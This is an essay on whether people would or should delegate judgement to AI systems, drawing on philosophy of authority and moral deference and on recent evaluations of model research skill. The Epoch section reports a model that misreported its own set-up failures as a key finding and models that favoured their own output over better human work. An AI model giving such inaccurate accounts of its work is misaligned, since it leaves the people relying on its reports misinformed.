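# Human agency and the delegation of judgement to machines

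## What it means to hand judgement to a machine

People have always handed parts of their thinking to tools and to one another. A calculator does the sums, a lawyer reads the contract, and a doctor's advice often settles what a patient does. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends what machines can do from sums and searches to work that used to count as judgement, such as weighing evidence, comparing options and advising someone on what to do. This raises the questions of whether people would hand such work over and how far they should.

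### Would and should

Observing people's behaviour can show whether they would delegate their judgement, but whether they should is a question about reasons, which observation cannot settle. In his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, the philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people would do this but should not. He thought that a large part of mankind gladly let others think for them, relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for diet. He blamed this on laziness and cowardice, and urged his readers to find the courage to use their own understanding.

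The mismatch can also run the other way, when people won't delegate to an algorithm even though its accuracy gives them a reason to. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) recount in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that people lose faith in an algorithm after they see it err, even when it goes on outperforming humans. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate.

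Still, the two questions are related, because what a person wants often bears on what she should do. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), Lubars and Tan give the example of an aspiring writer, who gains little from a machine that writes her novel, however good the novel. Their title also shows how easily the questions are confused, since it refers to what AI should do, while their study surveyed what people prefer. A preference does not settle what a person should do, because it can rest on a mistake about what the machine does well, or on a wish to avoid effort that she would not defend on reflection.

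### The terms

Higher-order cognitive abilities are reasoning, weighing evidence, evaluating options, moral judgement and choosing goals, as opposed to recall, calculation or routine execution. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) similarly describe inference, evaluation and justification as building blocks of thought. The boundary between the two groups of abilities is not sharp. Estimating a patient's odds, for example, involves calculation, but someone also has to judge which earlier patients resemble this one.

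Human agency is a person's capacity to form goals, judge how to pursue them and act on that judgement. Delegation is giving another party the task of deciding or acting on one's behalf, with or without the right to take it back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing work, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

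Decision authority is the right to decide what will be done. A person can keep it while delegating the work, as when a minister has officials draft the options. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, hold formal authority over a board they barely influence.

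Deference is adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, instead of weighing the reasons oneself. It can occur without delegation, as when a person keeps the right to decide but adopts whatever the adviser proposes. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "AI delegation" for something close to this: a person builds an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision while doing little to check it or compare alternatives, or while deliberating less herself. Asking a chatbot for background information does not meet this definition, but acting on its answer may.

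Cognitive offloading means giving a tool a bounded mental task while directing and checking the reasoning oneself. Psychologists often define the term more broadly, as any physical action that lowers the mental demands of a task. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) includes counting on one's fingers and writing a note. Shaw and Nave contrast offloading with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny.

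### Agency in degrees and kinds

It is tempting to picture agency as a single quantity that passes from person to machine. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, offer a more useful picture. Chai is a computer scientist and Railton a philosopher, and their working paper, which they wrote in 2025 and updated in July 2026, describes agents along seven dimensions:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the behaviours available.
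2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and spending resources on them.
3. Expectation: combining representation with goals to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when outcomes depart from expectations, and revising the expectations.
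7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

Each dimension of agency comes in degrees, so an agent has a profile across them rather than a single rank. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner learns the map of a room and starts itself when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to agency, provided their limits are kept in mind. More sophisticated agents have further capacities, including logical reasoning, self-reflection, understanding other minds and regulating themselves by norms. Current AI agents have an uneven profile, since they plan and choose sub-goals with some freedom, but humans mostly set their end goals.

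A person can therefore hand over one part of her agency and keep another, for example by letting a machine estimate outcomes while she chooses the goals. But some parts depend on others. In Chai and Railton's account, learning comes from the gap between what an agent expected and what happened, so a person who never forms her own expectation has nothing to compare with the result.

### One decision in five steps

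In a hypothetical case, a woman has a spinal condition that keeps her from walking far, and surgeons offer her an operation. Of 100 patients like her, 70 walk freely afterwards, 26 are no better and 4 die (these figures are invented). A machine could be involved in her decision at five points.

**1. The machine calculates the odds.** It works through the records of earlier patients and reports those three numbers. If she asks where they came from and uses them in her own way, this is cognitive offloading. She still decides how to turn the odds into a choice. Suppose she rates walking freely at 1, death at 0 and her present life at *v*. Under the usual rule of expected value, the operation is worth 0.70 + 0.26*v*, which exceeds *v* only when *v* is below about 0.95. A patient who rates her present life at 0.90 has reason to accept and one who rates it at 0.97 has reason to refuse, though the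 odds are the same. She may also reject the rule and decline to trade any risk of death for mobility. At this point she loses the choice of which outcomes to count and which patients to count as similar, which is a modest loss.

**2. It lists considerations.** The list covers the length of recovery, the drugs she could try first, the strain on her husband and the chance that the condition will worsen. She still does the weighing, but she has given up some control over what gets weighed, and she can't easily notice an omission by reading the list. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this point to companies, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. A good list may also widen her choice by including an alternative that neither she nor her surgeon had considered.

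**3. It recommends.** Her rights have not changed, since she can still refuse. Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much can shift all the same. A principal, the party with the right to decide, learns what her options are worth with probability *E*; her agent learns it with probability *e*. When she is informed she picks her own best option, worth *B* to her. When only the agent is informed she accepts his proposal, worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences fit hers. Before the cost of informing herself, her expected payoff is

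*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The principal is rational to accept the agent's proposal whenever α is above zero, because a blind choice could be worse. Yet the agent then controls the outcome in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. If patients understood their options in one case out of five, and the machine did in nine out of ten, its recommendations would decide the outcome in 72% of cases, even though patients signed every form. The model assumes that the agent has his own interests. For a machine, α would measure how well the principal's values fit whatever the machine's training rewarded.

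What she loses therefore depends on how she uses the advice. She has gained an adviser if she tests its reasons against her own values, but she has deferred if she adopts the advice because the machine is usually right. An observer could not tell the two apart from her decision alone. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest some signs: whether people adopt a recommendation that conflicts with their earlier view, whether they still seek second opinions, and whether they are willing to justify the choice in their own words. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that final approval is also a weak safeguard against influence, since AI suggestions can change the opinions people express even when they make the final decision.

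**4. It decides.** She now hands over the authority to decide as well as the work. She may keep her goals, if she stated them and the machine follows them, and she may keep the right to take the decision back until the surgery begins. Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that affect how much care delegation needs, and three of them call for more care here. The operation is irreversible. Nobody can fully verify the choice, because she will never see how the other option would have turned out. Success is partly subjective, because it depends on how she values her present life.

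*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how far AI assistants support their users' agency, uses the term "sourcehood" for what is at risk, the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of her actions. One can reply that she remains the source of the delegation, and that choosing a trustworthy proxy is itself an exercise of judgement. Patients already choose relatives as proxies, though relatives are imperfect ones. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which explores using an AI agent to represent a patient's values in planning future care, points out that human proxies often reinterpret or override the patient's wishes under stress. Chai and Railton worry more about the cumulative effect of many decisions. A person whose assistant acts for her may fail to develop competence, or lose it, and come to doubt that she is in a position to question the assistant.

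**5. It decides which decisions reach her at all.** The machine reviews her records, judges the operation unsuitable and never mentions it to her. She keeps authority over the decisions that do reach her, but she cannot object to or reverse one she doesn't know about. She keeps more authority if she sets the rule herself, for instance that the machine must report any treatment with a real prospect of restoring her ability to walk. She then controls what gets filtered out, and the machine only applies her rule.

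The five steps track her authority, not how clever the machine is. A crude rule that discards referrals above a certain age would put her at the last step, while a system of great medical skill could stop at the first. Older scales of automation tend to blur this distinction. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human altogether. In between is one that "informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to". Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such a list makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He treats automation and control as separate quantities, and thinks good design can often raise both. He also accepts that airbags and pacemakers should act without asking, because there is no time to ask.

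Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Their scale gives the user five possible roles, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In all of them the user makes the initial request, so the scale does not cover the woman who never learns that there was something to request. Wheeler and colleagues replace the single scale with four aspects of delegation that a person can set separately: execution, collaboration, leadership and authority.

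### What AI systems already do

In late 2026, people already bring symptoms, contracts, failing relationships and ethical dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models will estimate odds, list considerations and recommend a course of action. Agents built on these models can also act. Wheeler and colleagues describe agents that book travel, complete online payments and negotiate purchases, and that have run a small shop. Chai and Railton report that coding agents and other digital agents are at work across software engineering, research and business, and that most modern agents have components for reasoning, planning, memory and tool use. Robots lag behind these digital agents. When a system doesn't decide for its user, it may be designed not to rather than unable to. The assistants in *HumanAgencyBench*'s first tests consistently declined to make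 important life decisions for people, so the researchers added arguments for why the assistant should decide, such as the user's stress.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical arguments bear on whether people should delegate. They can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, or that a person's beliefs about expertise conflict with their beliefs about autonomy, but not how many patients would let a machine choose for them. Researchers can ask patients this directly in surveys, which can also cover situations too rare or too dangerous to stage, but the answers are people's predictions about themselves. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find that most of the evidence on advice in health, law and finance concerns intentions, willingness or self-reported use, rather than observed reliance in decisions that matter.

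Experiments observe what people do, and because the researcher changes one thing at random, such as whether the chatbot's answer is correct, a difference in behaviour has a known cause. The stakes are usually low, though, and someone who accepts a chatbot's answer to a puzzle might not accept its recommendation about surgery. Trials of joint work compare people alone, machines alone and the two together to detect team complementarity, which means that the pair does better than either would alone. These trials work best where there is a correct answer to score against, and the woman's decision has no correct answer that is independent of her values.

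Records of real use capture what people ask of AI systems in ordinary life, often on a very large scale and without relying on memory. A log can show that someone asked about an operation and what the machine replied, but it will seldom show whether they checked the reply or followed it. Studies of skill measure what people can still do without the machine. They need a comparison group that worked unaided, and they need to run long enough, since a study of a few weeks may miss a loss of skill that takes years to appear.

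## Arguments for keeping judgement in human hands

People who want judgement to stay with humans give two different arguments. Some argue that machines cannot judge, so when a person delegates a judgement to one, no judgement is made. Others argue that people should go on judging even if machines can do it well. Only the first argument would fail if a machine could judge well.

### Whether machines can judge

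In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning its users' statements into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with similar programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computing which option comes first, given a goal and a rule for ranking the options. Choosing takes judgement about which goals and considerations should count, and Weizenbaum thought that people draw this judgement from living a human life, with a body, a childhood, attachments and losses. The woman with the spinal condition is deciding when she works out that the operation is worthwhile if she rates her present life below 0.95, but she is choosing when she settles on a rating or refuses to gamble with her life at all.

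Weizenbaum's case rested only partly on what computers would fail to do. He conceded that a computer might produce court rulings and psychiatric judgements, some of them correct, but thought it would reach them on grounds no human being should accept. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked him what judges know that we could not tell a computer, and had himself answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because he was concerned with whether computers ought to be given the task.

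Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for the calculating ability at which AI systems excel, and "judgement" for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. He argued that a system capable of judgement would have to treat its representations as being about a real world and care whether they were right. A program might read spinal scans more accurately than a radiologist without caring that there is a patient. Cantwell Smith thought that the AI systems of 2019 lacked judgement and did not expect the methods then in use to produce it, but he did not claim that a machine could never have it.

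Either distinction can support the testable prediction that machines will do badly wherever a task needs judgement. Either can also support a claim about what judgement is, which evidence cannot test, that a machine with no stake in the outcome does not judge, however good its results.

The strongest evidence against this argument comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) thinks this prompted 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, to issue a declaration against the way AI companies pursue famous problems. Even these critics accept, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), that language models can now solve major open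 problems in many fields. Such work is far from routine, because it requires picking a few promising approaches out of a vast number, and no rule ranks them in advance.

A defender of Cantwell Smith can answer that proof is the ideal case for reckoning, since fixed rules determine whether each step is valid and a system can make many attempts and keep those that pass. This is a fair answer, but it changes the distinction between reckoning and judgement, which now depends on whether anyone can check the result rather than on how much insight the work takes. The revised view still predicts that machines will do well where success is measurable and worse where someone has to judge it.

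Recent results mostly fit this prediction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

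The models did much worse at judging which research proposal is worth pursuing, a question no benchmark settles. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Random guesses on 92 pairs would typically score about five points from 50%, so some of the apparent decline since August may be noise. The gap between models and humans is harder to explain as noise. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who can share a mistaken taste.

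*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the items on the grading sheets. Both did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that involve judgement. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a competent researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

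*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch's November results for six recent models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious fault in a delegate, because a person who asks a model to check its own work may never learn that anything is wrong.

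Epoch has also tested whether models can make a discovery from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

These gaps are a matter of degree, and some are closing fast. The top score on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points in under a month. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The evidence is good reason to distrust machines' open-ended judgement today, but it does not show that they are incapable of judgement.

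The evidence on moral judgement is thinner because most tests leave out the hard part, which is identifying the morally relevant facts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Nearly all of them presented short cases in which the experimenter had already picked out those facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. Only one paper made the model find the relevant facts in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information before judging. A few studies had people compare models' moral reasoning with humans', and in some of these the models did as well or better. These results provide little evidence about whether a model would notice, unprompted, that a patient is agreeing to surgery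 only to please her family.

Another argument is that a machine without a stake in the outcome does not judge at all. No test result could refute this, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the machine's recommendations are any worse. Its proponents need to explain why it should matter to a patient that her excellent advice came from a machine that was only reckoning. One explanation is that an adviser who doesn't care will fail in unusual cases, which is again a prediction about performance. Others are that nobody can hold the machine answerable, or that the patient loses something by relying on it. The last two would be reasons for people to keep judging even if the machine judged well.

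### Thinking for oneself

In *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. It is a person's own fault when she has enough understanding and lacks only the resolve to use it. His argument depends on the premises that most adults have enough understanding to direct their own lives, even if they would stumble at first, and that leaving this capacity unused is morally wrong. Kant allows a person to postpone enlightenment for a while in some matter, but he thinks that renouncing it altogether, for oneself or for later generations, violates the rights of humanity.

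The strongest reply starts from Kant's own definition. A patient who relies on her surgeon's account of the risks does so because she lacks medical knowledge, which courage would not supply. Her dependence is therefore not her own fault in Kant's sense. She also uses her understanding when she works out whom to trust. Kant seems to allow this in his 1786 essay *What Does It Mean to Orient Oneself in Thinking?*, which describes using one's own reason as asking whether the ground on which one accepts something could serve as a universal principle. The principle of believing advisers with a proven record on this kind of question could pass that test, whether the adviser is a person or a machine, but the principle of believing whatever saves one the trouble of thinking could not.

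On this reading, Kant's argument counts against a motive for delegating, and much delegation is unaffected by it. But people are poor judges of their own motives. A sensible patient and a lazy one would both say, "It knows better than I do." Kant adds that guardians have a stake in whether people delegate, since they make their charges timid by dwelling on the dangers of walking alone. Firms that sell advice may also gain when customers doubt themselves.

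Kant also separates obeying from thinking. He argues that an officer must carry out an order and a citizen must pay a tax, but both should be free to criticise the order or the tax in public. By analogy, a hospital clerk could follow a machine's scheduling decisions at work and still argue that the system treats some patients unfairly. She can do that only if she has kept enough judgement of her own to see the unfairness.

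### Knowing why

Another argument, specific to moral questions, is that people who defer to others may learn that an act is wrong without understanding why. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but comes to realise that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases.

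1. To act well, a person must do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. She can act for those reasons only if she grasps them.
3. Deference gives her the verdict without the grasp.
4. So a person who acts on deference may do the right thing, but she does not act well.

Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why such deference seems odd. Taking a chemist's word about a compound seems ordinary, and if there are moral facts that some people know better than others, taking their word should seem just as ordinary. One explanation is the ideal of acting with understanding. Another, which McGrath develops in later work, is that moral expertise is hard to verify independently. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but to check a moral adviser's verdicts, a person has to use her own moral judgement, which she was hoping not to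 rely on.

Suppose the woman with the spinal condition has a young son, and she wonders whether it would be wrong to accept a 4% risk of dying while he depends on her. A machine tells her it would not be wrong. If she accepts this because the machine is usually right, the only reason she can give her son is that the machine said so. She also could not tell whether the answer would be the same if the risk were 10%, or if he had no other parent.

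One reply is that people already defer to doctors, judges and friends without anyone thinking less of them. The examples of doctors and judges are easy to answer. A doctor mostly supplies non-moral facts and leaves the patient to decide what to do about them. A losing party must comply with a judge's ruling but need not believe it is right, and theories of authority such as Joseph Raz's explain why compliance can make sense without agreement.

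Deference to friends is harder to dismiss. A woman who knows that anger distorts her view of her brother may do well to ask a calmer friend whether she is treating him fairly, and to act on the answer before she can see why it is correct. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that if the other person is more likely to be right, refusing to defer means taking a greater risk of wronging someone. Here the woman would be exposing her brother to that risk in order to work out the answer herself.

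Enoch's point is enough to reject any outright ban on moral deference. Hills can still say that something is missing when the woman treats her brother rightly without understanding why it is right, but other considerations can outweigh this shortcoming. It will matter most when a mistake would mainly harm the person deciding, or when she will face similar cases later without help.

The defence of deferring to a friend applies to a machine only if there is comparable evidence that the machine is reliable. With friends, the evidence comes from seeing how they treat others over many years. In their survey of research on machines, Snoswell and colleagues found that three-quarters of the papers scored verdicts against a reference answer, although reasonable people disagree about many of the cases, and that none investigated whether the reasons a model gives actually led to its verdict. A machine's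 explanation can still help a user who is able to assess it, because an argument's soundness does not depend on its source, but she is then weighing reasons herself instead of deferring.

### Practice

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, is concerned with how repeated delegation affects a person over time. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) starts from Aristotle's view that people become good at acting well by doing it repeatedly in real situations and learning from the results. They learn to notice what matters, weigh it and respond in the right way. Vallor thinks this skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since a person can have it and fail to use it. She argues that machines can take away opportunities to practise it. If weapons select their own targets, soldiers get less practice in restraint, and if robots do the caring, relatives get less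 practice in patience. She concludes that people should not delegate so much that they lose the skill or never acquire it, because they will still need it, including for deciding when a machine has gone wrong.

This argument supports a limit on how much judgement people delegate in total. It does not count against any particular act of delegation, since one decision more or less makes no difference to a skill. The limit depends on how much practice people need to keep the skill, which only studies of their unaided skill could establish.

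Critics can also question the value of the lost practice. People improve with practice when they find out how well they did, but moral decisions often give little feedback. A manager may dismiss people unfairly for 20 years without becoming any fairer. A machine that prompted him to consider the employee's side might teach him more than another 20 years of such practice, and Vallor accepts that technology can improve moral skill as well as erode it. A learner's mistakes can also harm other people, and no hospital would allow an avoidable emergency so that its staff could practise compassion.

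The premise that people will go on needing the skill may hold even if machines improve. Navigators no longer need to find their longitude by the stars, but they can check a satellite position against a coastline, and anyone can see when a ship has run aground. If McGrath is right, there is no comparable check on moral advice, so people who lost the skill of moral judgement would also be unable to tell whether the machines' advice was any good.

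### The mathematicians' declaration

In mathematics, these arguments are made even when the machine's answers are right. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published their declaration on 11 September 2026, a week after AI solved one of the subject's biggest open problems. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem reliably brought new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists argue that rushed announcements of machine solutions supply the result without that process. They also raise a version of Vallor's concern, saying that years of training have served to produce people who can understand and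 ask new questions, as well as to produce answers.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives the fullest argument for putting understanding first. He argues that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively, because learners have to explore and reconstruct the ideas themselves. Nor, in his view, can people skip understanding and just ask for the answers they need, since without it they tend to ask the wrong questions. His example of a result without understanding is human work, Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture (a famous problem about whole numbers). It has had little impact because other mathematicians could not fully follow it. Cohn finds that current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Better explanations would fix that weakness, but readers would still need to work through the ideas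 themselves.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians already defer, since they routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Building on a machine proof that a computer has checked would be the same kind of deference. This is the point about doctors and friends applied to mathematics, and it works well for any single theorem but less well for the whole subject. When a mathematician borrows a theorem today, other people usually understand it and can correct, extend or teach it. If machines produced most theorems faster than anyone could study them, there might be no one who understood them well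 enough to do this.

Other critics doubt that mathematicians value understanding as much as the medallists say. Pachter argues that a community with that goal would have taken better care of its students and ideas. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who also wrote for Proofs and Prompts, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities reward people for how many papers they publish. He finds it strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The medallists could accept both criticisms of how mathematicians behave and still be right about what they ought to do.

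In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, says that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, while others value solving problems mainly as a means to understanding. He places himself in the first group, and he does not want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong. Yet he also recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he later understood that topic much better than if someone had taught it to him. So even a mathematician who cares most about answers may need to have worked on problems that a machine could have solved.

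The claim that understanding is the goal applies to only some of the things people might delegate. A patient sees a surgeon for treatment rather than to learn about spines, and a correct estimate of her odds is useful to her even if she could never have produced it. The claim is stronger when she asks whether the operation is worth the risk, because she will have to live with the answer and may have to explain it to her son.

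## Arguments for deferring to a machine that judges better

Enoch's reason for deferring to a friend is that the friend is more likely to be right. The same reason applies to any machine that judges better than its user. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based his theory of authority on a similar idea. He was writing about governments and courts, but his main conditions concern how well people do by following an authority, so they can also apply to a machine.

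### Raz's account of authority

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz argues that authority can be justified as a service to the people under it. Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, had argued in 1970 that nothing could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's, because a rational person has a duty to act on her own assessment of right and wrong. According to Raz's "normal justification thesis", an official normally has authority over a citizen if she would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following his directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, citizens already have reason to pay a fair share towards public goods, and a good tax authority helps them by working out what that share is.

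Raz also holds that a directive pre-empts the reasons behind it, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board has already weighed the fun against the nuisance, so a member who weighed both the ban and the nuisance would count the nuisance twice.

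The independence condition limits these arguments to cases where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of government psychologists who could pick better friends for a man called Alf than he would pick himself. It would still be better for Alf to choose his own friends.

This kind of authority binds people only on matters where they would do better by following it. A machine that estimates surgical risk could have authority over a patient but not over an exceptionally good surgeon. The woman with the spinal condition gains nothing by estimating her own odds of walking again, so that question easily meets both of Raz's conditions. But she has a strong claim to decide for herself how highly to rate her present life, even if a machine could somehow do it better.

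### Whether a machine can hold authority at all

Philosophers distinguish authority over belief, such as a doctor's authority on a diagnosis, from authority over action, such as a court's. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could have authority over belief, because it depends on being reliable and better placed to know, and may not require having beliefs or intending to communicate them. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) disagrees, arguing that predictive accuracy can't give an AI system genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to a similar objection by saying that AI can be a source of authority over belief without being an expert. This seems right, since a parent would be mistaken to trust her hand over a working thermometer, even though the thermometer is not an expert on fevers.

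Authority over action is harder to justify. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall argues that better results are the wrong kind of reason for it, because people under genuine authority are accountable to someone for complying. His example is a financial adviser whose clients would do better by following his instructions. A client who ignores him may be foolish, but he has no standing to demand that she obey. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow a directive without owing it to whoever issued it. Raz could also say that the client is free not to pursue wealth, or that running her own finances matters more than running them well. Even if Raz is right about duties in general, a medical machine looks much more like the financial adviser than a court. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better may therefore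 give orders.

Some theories also require an authority to intend its directives to give people reasons, which language models arguably cannot do. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, argue that law can come into being without such an intention. They describe an ordinance that the 35-member council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, adopted in 2023. A councillor later revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a 49-word prompt. He had kept this quiet because he thought his colleagues would otherwise refuse to vote on it. The case shows that a text can become law even if its drafter intended nothing, but the ordinance became law because councillors with the authority to pass it did so. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that the neglected question is why the people who control automated systems are entitled to use them to make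 decisions about others, which would remain open even if the systems were perfectly accurate.

### When to override a more accurate machine

Suppose a doctor has to judge whether each patient's leg pain comes from the spine. She is right 70% of the time, and a machine is right 85% of the time. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. The possible outcomes are as follows.

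| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| **Doctor wrong** | 25.5% | 4.5% |

Suppose a doctor answers yes/no questions with 70% accuracy, a machine answers them with 85% accuracy, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 36% of cases, and the doctor is right in 29% of those disagreements. If she always overrides the machine when they disagree, her accuracy stays at 70%. If she sides with it in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy rises to 77.5%, and if she always sides with it, to 85%. Lange's track-record argument for pre-emption is that any compromise between her view and the machine's makes her less accurate than always deferring to it.

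The figures are averages, though, and whether to defer in a particular disagreement depends on who is more accurate on cases like it. Suppose that in one case out of five the doctor notices something that isn't in the machine's data, such as how the patient climbed onto the table, and that she is right in 95% of those cases, which means she is right in about 64% of the others. If she trusts herself in those cases and the machine in the rest, overall accuracy rises to 87%. But she has to recognise those cases correctly. If she is right only 75% of the time when she thinks she has special information, the same policy gives 83%, which is worse than always deferring.

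A known weakness of the machine can also justify overriding it. Suppose that one patient in ten has a metal implant that blurs the scan, and the machine is right for 40% of these patients and 90% of the others. If the doctor takes over the patients with implants and is right for 70% of them, overall accuracy rises from 85% to 88%. She doesn't need to be unusually good at reading blurred scans, but someone must have told her about the implants.

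Lange's own proposal allows for such cases. It has the user defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the machine;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the machine plausibly did not consider.

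Lange presents this as an alternative to pre-emption, because the machine's output becomes one reason among others. In practice the two views are close. Someone who correctly weighs her own 70% reliable opinion against the machine's 85% reliable one will side with the machine every time unless she has further evidence, and Raz also lets people override a directive in clear cases. On the related question of obeying the state, *Against Deference to Authority* argues that an automatic habit of obedience that people can break probably leads to better outcomes than excluding their own reasons. Lange hopes that watching for exceptions will preserve experts' skills. It may not, since a doctor could learn to check for implants and forget how to diagnose the pain.

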